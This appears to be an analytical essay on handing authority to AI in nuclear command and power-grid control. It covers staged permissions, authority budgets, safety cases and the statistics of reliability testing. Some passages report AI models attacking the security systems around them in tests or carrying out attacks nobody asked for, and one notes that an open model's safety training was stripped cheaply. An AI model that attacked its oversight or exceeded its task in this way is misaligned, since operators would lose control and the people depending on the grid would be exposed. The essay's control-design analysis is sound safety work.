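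Faster targeting gives people less time to check the intelligence behind a strike. AI shortened the US targeting process considerably in the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence. The strike shows that formal approval guarantees little if nobody checks the information it rests on. One case cannot show that AI makes such strikes more common, because bad intelligence also led to them before AI.

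### Less time to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and one launched from a submarine takes about 15. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive within six minutes. A hypersonic glide vehicle isn't much faster than an ordinary long-range missile, but according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), it leaves defenders less time because it can manoeuvre around sensors, so they detect it later.

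Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. AI Frontiers cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days and officials later discarded them. A president with six minutes to decide would not have time to reconsider in this way.

AI might give some of this time back. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would let more decision-makers confer for longer. This is a serious argument for using AI in assessment, since the time pressure would remain without it. But the benefit depends on how commanders use the time saved. If software shortens the assessment by three minutes, the president could have that time to think, or the armed forces could plan to launch three minutes earlier.

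The deadline depends on how a country plans to respond. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions, or only once the attack was over. Its submarines are the forces most likely to survive a first strike, so it may not have to decide within six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders and communications. The deaths are a weak reason to hurry, because retaliation cannot stop missiles already in flight. Losing leaders and communications is a stronger one, since somebody has to survive to give the order and be able to reach the submarines. Tougher communications would help with that, and AI could contribute by finding working routes through a damaged network, which would not require it to judge whether a warning is real.

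### Shared networks

Conventional and nuclear forces often use the same equipment. The US military's most secure communications satellites have nuclear certification, but Hays notes that they mostly carry conventional traffic. An enemy that attacked them to disrupt conventional operations could seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. Kimball adds that a cyberattack on a shared command network could cause the same confusion, and that a configuration error in software meant for conventional forces could affect nuclear ones.

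AI gives armed forces another reason to connect these systems, because a model that finds patterns can use data from all of them. But mistakes can then spread from one system to another. A model that tracks trucks for a conventional campaign might mislabel some as mobile missile launchers, and another system might then report that the enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces. The president might never learn that the report began with that error. Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. They would then at least know where to be sceptical.

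People may also be tempted to attack a rival's command network. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that other researchers ran with military officers, government officials and academics. Many players who could hack the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The results suggest that a vulnerable command system is dangerous even if its owner never misreads a warning, though the crisis was invented and the figures are not forecasts. Connecting AI tools to such a system can add vulnerabilities, but AI could also remove some by finding flaws in the system's software.

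Sharing networks still has advantages. More sensors can give earlier warning, and more communication routes make it harder for an enemy to cut off a president. In 2024 the head of Strategic Command described better integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities as one of AI's benefits. Complete separation would be expensive and could leave the nuclear system with fewer backups.

Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. He also wants early-warning AI to be physically disconnected from launch systems, and he opposes using AI to select nuclear targets. As in a power grid, physical separation would stop a machine from acting by itself, but it would not stop a person from acting on a false warning.

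### Would leaders surrender the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that fears about AI launching nuclear weapons are misplaced because no leader would give up such power. Politicians usually trust their own judgment, and a democratic leader who proposed handing the decision to AI would face public outrage. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. Nuclear targets are also mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces need AI less than in conventional war, where they have to find and hit thousands of moving targets.

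This argument is persuasive when a leader is alive and in command. But the Soviet Union worried that an American strike might kill its leaders, so in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to ensure that it could still retaliate.

Sources disagree on whether the Soviet Perimeter system left the final launch decision to a person. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Perimeter, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had no working link to the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, but left the launch to that officer. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* instead describes a system that would have automatically launched all the remaining missiles at the United States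 after detecting an attack.

Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Russia has an interest in making others believe this, and outsiders cannot easily check.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. One explanation of its purpose is that Soviet leaders could wait out a doubtful warning because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. A simple ban on automation would give up this advantage. The advantage depends on the system reacting to explosions on the ground, which are much harder to misread than radar tracks.

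So leaders may well refuse to give up the launch decision while they can make it themselves, but delegate it for when they cannot. Even a leader who never delegates it can lose much of their control through the information they receive. AI Frontiers largely accepts this, since it lists misperception and shorter decision times among the ways AI could make nuclear war more likely.

### Automated retaliation

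Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known case for an American counterpart to Perimeter. They argue that new weapons could hit the United States before its president can respond, and that an enemy who expects this might be tempted to strike first. They propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An AI system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledge AI's many failures and present the system as one of several unattractive options.

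Their follow-up, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, proposes that the president work through possible attacks with advisers soon after taking office and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president during an attack of the response chosen for the most similar scenario, and the president would still decide. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis and announce to the enemy, it would authorise the response by itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they didn't.

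Parts of this proposal are sensible. A president who has thought through the options in peacetime is likely to decide better than one who first sees them during an attack. But that preparation does not require AI, let alone an automatic mode.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. Whether automatic mode is an exception depends on what counts as the decision. A human would have approved the response, perhaps years earlier, and approved switching the system on. But nobody would have judged whether the specific warning was real, which is the judgment that mattered in 1960 and 1983.

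The claim that automation makes threats more credible has some experimental support. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Some respondents read that Putin would personally decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, and others read that a computer would launch them automatically. All three surveys gave at least some evidence that the automated threat was more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

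These surveys also found drawbacks to automated threats. Members of the public thought they were more likely to cause an accidental launch, although members of Parliament did not. An automated threat also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, compared with a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real enemy might suspect a bluff. Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a first strike, whereas the threat in the surveys protected an invasion. Aggressors can therefore use automation too, if it does strengthen threats.

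A reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster" and said Lowther and McGiffin were too optimistic about future automation. The earlier detector example shows why the reliability of automation matters. Suppose a president uses automatic mode for a 30-day crisis, and the system launches on any alarm from that detector, which gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. The chance of a mistaken launch during the crisis is about 0.3%. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an enemy attack, automatic mode makes sense only if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than 0.3 percentage points.

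If two detectors must agree and their false alarms are unrelated, the chance of a mistaken launch falls to about 1 in 3 million, and even a small gain in deterrence would justify automatic mode. If 1% of false alarms have a shared cause, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 1 in 33,000. The requirement that several algorithms agree is therefore the most important part of the proposal. Different algorithms can catch one another's calculation errors, but they would all be wrong if they read the same false data, as they would have with the 1979 training tape.

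A president can ask a question that nobody thought of when the system was built, or wait for the first explosion before retaliating. Automatic mode removes both options in exchange for a deterrent benefit that the experiments support only weakly. Still, today's president relies on the same sensors as an automatic system would and might also believe the tape, and a panicking president could be worse than a well-designed machine. The case for automatic mode would be stronger for a country without submarines or other forces that could survive a first strike, because such a country would lose more by waiting.

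## How is authority extended in stages?

Most work on a power grid can be handed to an AI system in stages. An operator can let the system run one battery for fifteen minutes, review what it did, and then decide whether to allow more. An automatic mode for nuclear retaliation would hand over the decision in a single step, because nobody can test it on a small nuclear attack first.

Six cyber agencies from five countries recommend a gradual approach to AI agents in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, suggests first looking for a simpler solution, such as dropping a low-value task. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes its conclusion that organisations should start agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks and deploy them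 incrementally. That conclusion does not specify how large each increment should be or what evidence should be required before it.

### A ladder for forty batteries

Suppose a regional grid operator has 40 battery sites. Each can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW and stores 40 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for four hours at full power. Conventional software runs the batteries today, and the operator hopes an AI system would run them better. The table shows one possible set of stages, with invented limits.

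| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed to enter | Who signs off | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Make decisions on three years of past data, offline. | A written task and operating envelope. | Project engineer | It breaks a limit, and the engineers redesign it. |
| Simulation | Run all 40 sites in a simulated grid. | In replay, it stays within every limit and beats the current software. | Project engineer and a grid planner | It causes a simulated blackout. |
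| Shadow mode | Read live data, with no means of sending commands. | It copes with simulated storms, sensor faults and false data. | Control room manager | Its live decisions are clearly worse than its simulated ones. |
| Recommendations | Show operators proposals for any site. | Six months in shadow mode, with an explanation for every serious disagreement with operators. | Control room manager | Operators miss too many planted errors. |
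| Action after approval | Send commands to 4 sites once an operator accepts: up to 10 MW each, for up to an hour. | Operators catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors. | A safety board outside the project | A command differs from what the operator accepted. |
| Limited action alone | Run 4 sites: up to 5 MW each, 15 minutes per action, 40 MWh a day in total. | Three months of correct commands and a successful shutdown drill. | Safety board | It tries to exceed a limit, or a shutdown drill fails. |
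| Wider action | Run 12 sites: up to 10 MW each, two hours per action, 240 MWh a day in total. | Six months of limited action and a safety case. | Safety board and an outside reviewer | The same events, or six months without a renewal. |

Replaying past data takes few resources and exposes crude mistakes. The system might beat the current software on most evenings, but on six others sell nearly all its energy at five o'clock and have none left when a power plant fails at eight. The engineers could then require every battery to stay at least 20% charged. But replay can't show how the market would have responded to the system's decisions. A large discharge, for example, would have lowered the price and changed what other plants did.

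A simulated grid reacts to the system's actions, at least in the ways its designers thought of. Engineers can also use it to try things they would never do to real equipment, such as telling the system that an empty battery is 90% full. Shadow mode then exposes the system to problems that nobody modelled. For example, one site's data might arrive 40 seconds late, so the system keeps responding to conditions that have already passed.

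The later stages involve people and equipment. Suppose an operator accepts a proposal at 5:00 and the system sends the command at 5:04, after a line has failed. Shadow mode would not have revealed this problem, because the system sent no commands then. One remedy is for each approval to expire after a minute.

With a person's approval, the system may use up to 10 MW per site for an hour, but when it begins acting without approval, the limit drops to 5 MW for 15 minutes. How long the system should stay at each stage depends on how many trials it takes to detect a rare failure.

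The last stage stops at 12 sites because of what the grid can withstand. If the system charged all 12 at full power when they should have been discharging, the grid would be 240 MW short. The region keeps 300 MW in reserve in case its largest power plant fails, so it could absorb the mistake. With all 40 sites, the same mistake would cause a shortfall of 800 MW. A longer record of good decisions would be evidence that this mistake is less likely, but it wouldn't reduce the shortfall. To automate the other 28 sites, the operator would need more reserve, a different system for some of the batteries, or strict limits on how quickly the batteries may change their output.

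### Authority budgets and other safeguards

A 15-minute limit does little by itself because the system can repeat the action. Four sites discharging at 5 MW each release 5 MWh in 15 minutes, so repeated actions could drain four full batteries to their 20% minimum in about six and a half hours. The daily cap of 40 MWh stops the system after eight actions.

Tsipursky calls a cap on delegated power an "authority budget" in *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*. An agent may act freely within the budget but needs a person's approval to go beyond it. In a talk at a conference for AI engineers, Malhotra (2026) proposed replacing yes-or-no permissions with budgets based on quantity, speed, reversibility and observation. For the batteries, quantity is the daily energy cap and speed is how quickly their output may change. Accounting for observation could mean a smaller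 budget at night, when fewer people are watching.

The budget should apply to all agents together. If the operator ran three copies of the system and gave each its own 40 MWh, they could discharge 120 MWh in total. Tsipursky similarly concludes from the Hugging Face attack that agents that pool credentials and tools can have more authority than any one permission screen shows.

Under least privilege, the battery system would have no access to breakers, relay settings or customer records. Its permissions should also expire, so that a forgotten or stolen password soon stops working. AI companies have begun to require this of their customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which lets approved security staff use its models with fewer blocks on cyber work, requires customers to replace their software's access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier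 will no longer accept long-lived keys.

Malhotra suggests an "undo test" before granting autonomy, under which an action needs a second key, held by someone else, if nobody can undo it or its damage would be unacceptable. Most battery commands pass, because the operator can recharge a battery. Commands that use the energy reserved for restarting the grid after a blackout fail the test, as do changes to a site's fire protection. A second copy of the same model shouldn't hold the key, for the reasons DeBardeleben gives against letting one process both propose and approve actions.

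DeBardeleben also thinks limits should depend on how likely an organisation is to notice a failure. A battery that disconnects sets off an alarm, but one that wears out twice as fast because the system overuses it may go unnoticed for a year. The operator could cap charging cycles and inspect the batteries regularly. It would also need a log that the system cannot edit, recording what the system read, which version of the model was running, what commands it gave and who approved them.

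Shutting the system down can itself go wrong. If 12 batteries discharging at full power all stopped at once, the grid would lose 120 MW, as if a medium-sized power plant had failed. The controllers at each site should therefore be able to lower the output gradually without the AI system, and operators should practise this while the batteries are running.

The model's supplier may also stop the system without asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's monitoring for unauthorised behaviour may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Some users can review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's developer interface stops. A battery operator using this interface would have to make sure the grid could cope with an interruption at any moment.

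### What a safety case adds

The ladder produces a pile of test results, but someone still has to explain why they justify the next step. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For wider action, the main claim might be that the battery system can't cause a disturbance worse than losing the region's largest power plant. It would rest on four supporting claims:

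- The system cannot use more than 12 sites or 10 MW per site. Tests in which engineers try to exceed these limits support this.
- The grid can absorb a 240 MW mistake. Power-flow calculations support this.
- Operators can stop the system without causing a new disturbance. Records of shutdown drills support this.
- No other system will make the same mistake at the same time.

The operator may have no evidence for the last claim, and writing out the argument makes that gap easier to see. Suppose a neighbouring region runs the same model with the same limits, and the two regions share the 300 MW reserve. A shared flaw could leave them 480 MW short. Both systems could have passed every stage, because no stage tested them together.

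The argument depends little on the model being well behaved, because the first three claims are about the site controllers, the grid and the operators, which engineers can check independently of the model. If the model became less reliable, the argument would stay much the same, though the operator would have more small mistakes to correct.

Thapa and colleagues would judge trustworthiness under realistic conditions, including missing information, an active attacker and an emergency. A shutdown drill on a quiet morning with a full crew is weak evidence of what would happen in a storm at night.

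A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an independent review found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The outside reviewer on the battery ladder should therefore try to prove the safety case wrong and be free to say that the evidence is missing.

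### Clinical trials and aircraft certification

Drug testing is the best-known staged process of this kind. In phase 1, researchers usually give a new drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand people. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it, and monitoring continues because some harms are too rare to appear in a trial.

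Drug researchers have to state in advance what result would count as success, which makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result as a success. In many large trials, an independent committee reviews the data during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If a utility gives more authority to every AI system it tries, it should question whether its stages are testing anything.

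Even a small trial can expose too many people at once. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, within minutes of one another. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals, but all six suffered organ failure. If the doctors had waited to see how the first volunteer reacted, they could have spared the others. A battery operator should likewise begin limited action at one site instead of four.

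Aircraft certification depends less on gradually increasing exposure. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must show that failures likely to destroy it are extremely improbable, usually taken to mean about one per billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure. Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so the evidence comes mainly from analysing how parts fail and testing them on the ground, plus limited test flights.

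The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of expanding a system's authority after its safety analysis. The plane's automatic system for pushing the nose down was originally meant to move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees. Journalists and investigators found that the safety analysis Boeing gave the regulator still used the old figure and did not account for the system activating repeatedly. The system also relied on a single sensor. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An authority budget for total movement could have limited the damage, as the daily cap does for the batteries.

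Neither precedent transfers fully to AI. A drug in a pharmacy is the same substance that researchers tested in phase 3, but an AI supplier may replace its model before the trial is over. The battery system needs at least 15 months to get from shadow mode to wider action, but OpenAI went from its first model with "High" cyber capability to its first with "Critical" capability in about seven months. The operator could require the supplier to keep the old version available while a new version repeated the early stages and ran in shadow mode beside it. That would cost money and leave the operator using an older model, perhaps with security flaws that the new version fixes.

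Patients also consent to a clinical trial, while the people connected to a grid may never learn that a trial is under way. A failure at one site can affect all of them, whereas one patient's bad reaction doesn't normally spread to the next. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often two independent pumps will both fail, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model facing a situation that is unfamiliar or arranged by an attacker.

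### Staged release of the models

Developers also release some models in stages. Staged release limits who may use a model, whereas the ladder limits what the model may do. The two are easy to confuse because both are often called "access".

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without offering it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw the model found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything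 like Mythos widely.

Anthropic soon expanded the programme, adding about 150 organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it introduced three tiers, each of which includes the newer Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, with the safeguards for different tiers. The model made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations.

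| Tier | Main users | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Any customer | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Security teams, including those at most critical infrastructure operators | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Up to 75 people per organisation who test systems by attacking them | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| Specialized Access | Up to 25 people per organisation who test systems such as power grids | Not reported | Not reported |

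The model is the same in every row, and only the safeguards differ. An intruder who obtained a Red Team account would therefore gain a great deal, which helps explain the strict rules about keys. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify, and most operators are expected to need only Defense Access.

With early access, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security. But utilities may benefit less than software companies from a few months' head start. According to POWER, installing a fix in grid equipment can require a planned outage, help from the vendor and a regulator's approval, which may take months or years.

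OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra in September. It had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It planned a broad release with strong safeguards. It offered the full cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them next to defenders in Daybreak's basic tier. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

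Part of OpenAI's evidence was a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra sometimes carried out attacks nobody had asked for. Astra would have looked much safer to a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's test than to one who saw both, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to sign off at the higher stages.

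A proposal from September 2026 would take decisions about access away from developers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define three tiers:

- **AI for learning**, which anyone could download and use anonymously.
- **AI for exploration**, for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability.
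- **Frontier AI**, which only vetted organisations could use, through a service that records their activity and can cut them off.

Toh and Jain would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would determine its tier. The battery system would belong in the top tier even if it used a small model, because its purpose is to control critical infrastructure. It would stay there whether it was in shadow mode or running 12 sites, so the tiers could not replace the ladder.

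The proposal's argument is strongest for models that anyone can download. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed one such model's safety training for less than $200. Developers can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, and they learn little about altered versions from testing the original. Toh and Jain would keep only frontier models off public download, since they accept that open models have benefits such as private use and independent auditing. A battery operator would gain another benefit from an open model, since nobody else could replace or switch off its copy partway through the stages. The proposal is untested, and it would do little about frontier models that developers in other countries publish.

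### How ladders fail

Promoting a system usually makes someone money. Suppose limited action earns the battery operator $1 million a year and wider action would earn $6 million. Each extra month of testing then costs more than $400,000. The people running the project will feel that loss every month, while the disaster they are guarding against may never happen. They should agree on the criteria for promotion before they see the test results, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the decision should apply them.

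Developers face the same pressure. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. Defenders had good reasons to want the models, so this doesn't prove that either company moved too soon. But outsiders could judge the timing properly only if the companies had said beforehand what evidence would justify each step.

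Tsipursky, who advises companies on adopting AI, argues that strong safeguards speed up adoption because they increase trust. This may be true over several years, and an accident at the first utility could delay adoption at all the others. But his only evidence is his own experience, and his claim won't feel true to a manager who is losing $400,000 this month.

Approval can become routine even when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose an operator sees 60 proposals per shift and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous proposal then appears about once every 17 shifts, and an operator who accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time. The utility might treat the high acceptance rate as a reason for promotion, although it can't tell from the rate whether the operator agreed with the proposals or stopped reading them. The ladder therefore includes planted errors. The operator sees a few deliberately bad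 proposals, which the software prevents from reaching the batteries, and the utility counts how many the operator approves.

It may also be impractical to move a system back down the ladder. After a few years, the utility may have reassigned its operators and come to depend on the extra income, so returning the system to an earlier stage looks more dangerous than leaving it where it is. Old permissions also tend to remain in place when the rules change. When Anthropic introduced its tiers, existing Glasswing members moved to the highest one without a new review for the models they already used. They had passed an earlier review, but new applicants must meet stricter requirements.

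After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, resumed smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. This shows that a company can go back a stage even when delay is expensive. However, OpenAI set the new requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

Reversal is easier when it happens by default. On the battery ladder, permission for wider action lapses after six months, so the system returns to limited action unless someone renews it. Anthropic's program has a similar rule for the number of users in accounts for software developers. If an organisation exceeds the cap in the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. The battery operator could also limit the system to recommendations for one week every few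 months, which would give staff practice and test whether the operator can still withdraw the system's authority to act.

Automatic demotion gives employees a reason to hide faults if every reported fault costs the project months of income. Aviation deals with this partly by protecting people who report their own honest mistakes. The battery operator could do the same and reserve automatic demotion for events the site controllers record, such as an attempt to exceed 5 MW.

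## How much testing would justify trust?

On the battery ladder, the AI system spends six months in shadow mode and three months sending approved commands before it may act alone. Nothing in the ladder shows that those periods are long enough. How much a clean record proves depends on its length and on how rare the failure being guarded against is. Statisticians have a simple rule relating the two.

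### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest p that survives is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

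p ≈ 3 / n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into never having seen a complication. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

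To show that the battery system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, its operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, according to the table in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, and the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total.

| Failures seen | Number that replaces the 3 | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 |
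|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 105,000 |

The operator should choose the number of trials in advance. If it plans 30,000, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,000, a bad system gets two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 would pass such a test about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

Disasters are much harder to rule out than bad decisions. In the break-even example, the utility could accept one added disaster in 2,000 system-years, so it would need about 6,000 system-years without a disaster. A thousand utilities could accumulate these in six years if their systems' failures were independent.

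Even 6,000 system-years of testing is too little if human operators also cause disasters, because the utility then has to distinguish the human rate of 1 in 500 a year from the limit of 1 in 400. By a standard calculation, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing a system exactly as safe as the humans would require more than 50,000 system-years, during which more than 100 disasters would happen.

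### Two results from 1993

Engineers met this problem long before frontier models, because by the 1990s software was flying airliners that had to meet the one-in-a-billion standard.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

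t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After an observer has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000. To have the same chance of a billion more hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

The same formula requires less testing than the rule of three. After 2,000 system-years without a disaster, it puts the chance of one in the next year at about 1 in 2,000, so a utility that wanted a best estimate could stop there instead of going on to 6,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. That is reasonable when the information is good. But Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million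 hours, and tests for only a thousand, must more or less believe the system meets that requirement before the test begins.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this problem. As testers fixed faults in a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Almost twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

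Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

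Butler and Finelli also examined having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, joint failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently.

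Neither paper claims that software cannot be this reliable. Some products have achieved very high reliability, but their makers knew it only after many copies had run for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could establish such reliability in advance for complex software. Butler and Finelli saw an unappealing choice between accepting a weaker requirement and no longer claiming to have measured whether the system meets it.

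Slow systems are an exception if engineers can test them quickly. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. On a grid, this makes day-ahead scheduling easier to test than frequency control. A scheduler makes one plan a day, so making 30,000 plans in operation would take 82 years, but simulating them at one a minute would take three weeks. Someone would still have to judge whether each plan was safe.

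In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that they thought their earlier message still held. They denied setting a single numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

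### Why AI trials prove less than they seem to

All this arithmetic was worked out for software that stays the same and for trials that resemble real use. AI systems strain both conditions.

The battery system decides every 15 minutes, so it would make 30,000 decisions in about 313 days. But decisions made on the same mild afternoon are nearly identical. If a flaw that spoils one decision would spoil every decision that day, the operator has only 313 independent trials and can claim only that fewer than about one day in 104 would be bad. Results from a thousand copies of a model running in the same storm are not independent either.

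Conditions also change. A disaster might be possible only during an extreme cold spell, which comes once in 50 years. A record of 6,000 clean system-years would then include about 120 cold spells, enough to put an upper limit of 1 in 40 on the chance of disaster in each. If cold spells started to come once in ten years, the same record would be compatible with one disaster every 400 years. That is five times the rate the utility allows, although the model is no worse than before.

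A system's record in one kind of work therefore shouldn't count towards trusting it with another. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery argues that the Pentagon should use statistical tests to accredit models for specific uses, instead of granting a general seal of approval. Civil operators may find this difficult. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure runs continuously and leaves little time for testing, while much research on AI security assumes offline tests and attackers with limited powers.

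A system that fails on one input in a million has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 random trials, but an attacker can search for such an input and, after finding it, use it every time. The failure rate under attack depends on how hard these inputs are to find, and random trials show almost nothing about that. Testers can attack the system themselves, but if they fail, that shows only that it withstood those testers.

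A model update may invalidate all the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued that even an ordinary software repair can make a system worse by an unlimited amount, and the only way they saw to trust a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards. In some large systems, a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. The concern is even stronger for AI models, because retraining can change their behaviour in many situations at once. If 1,000 utilities share a model and the supplier replaces it every six months, each version accumulates 500 system-years and none reaches 6,000.

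The old evidence may still be useful. The operator can run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and examine every case in which they disagree. If they disagree on 1 decision in 1,000, engineers have 30 cases to study out of 30,000. But agreement on ordinary days doesn't show that the versions would agree in emergencies, which matter most.

### When a model recognises a test

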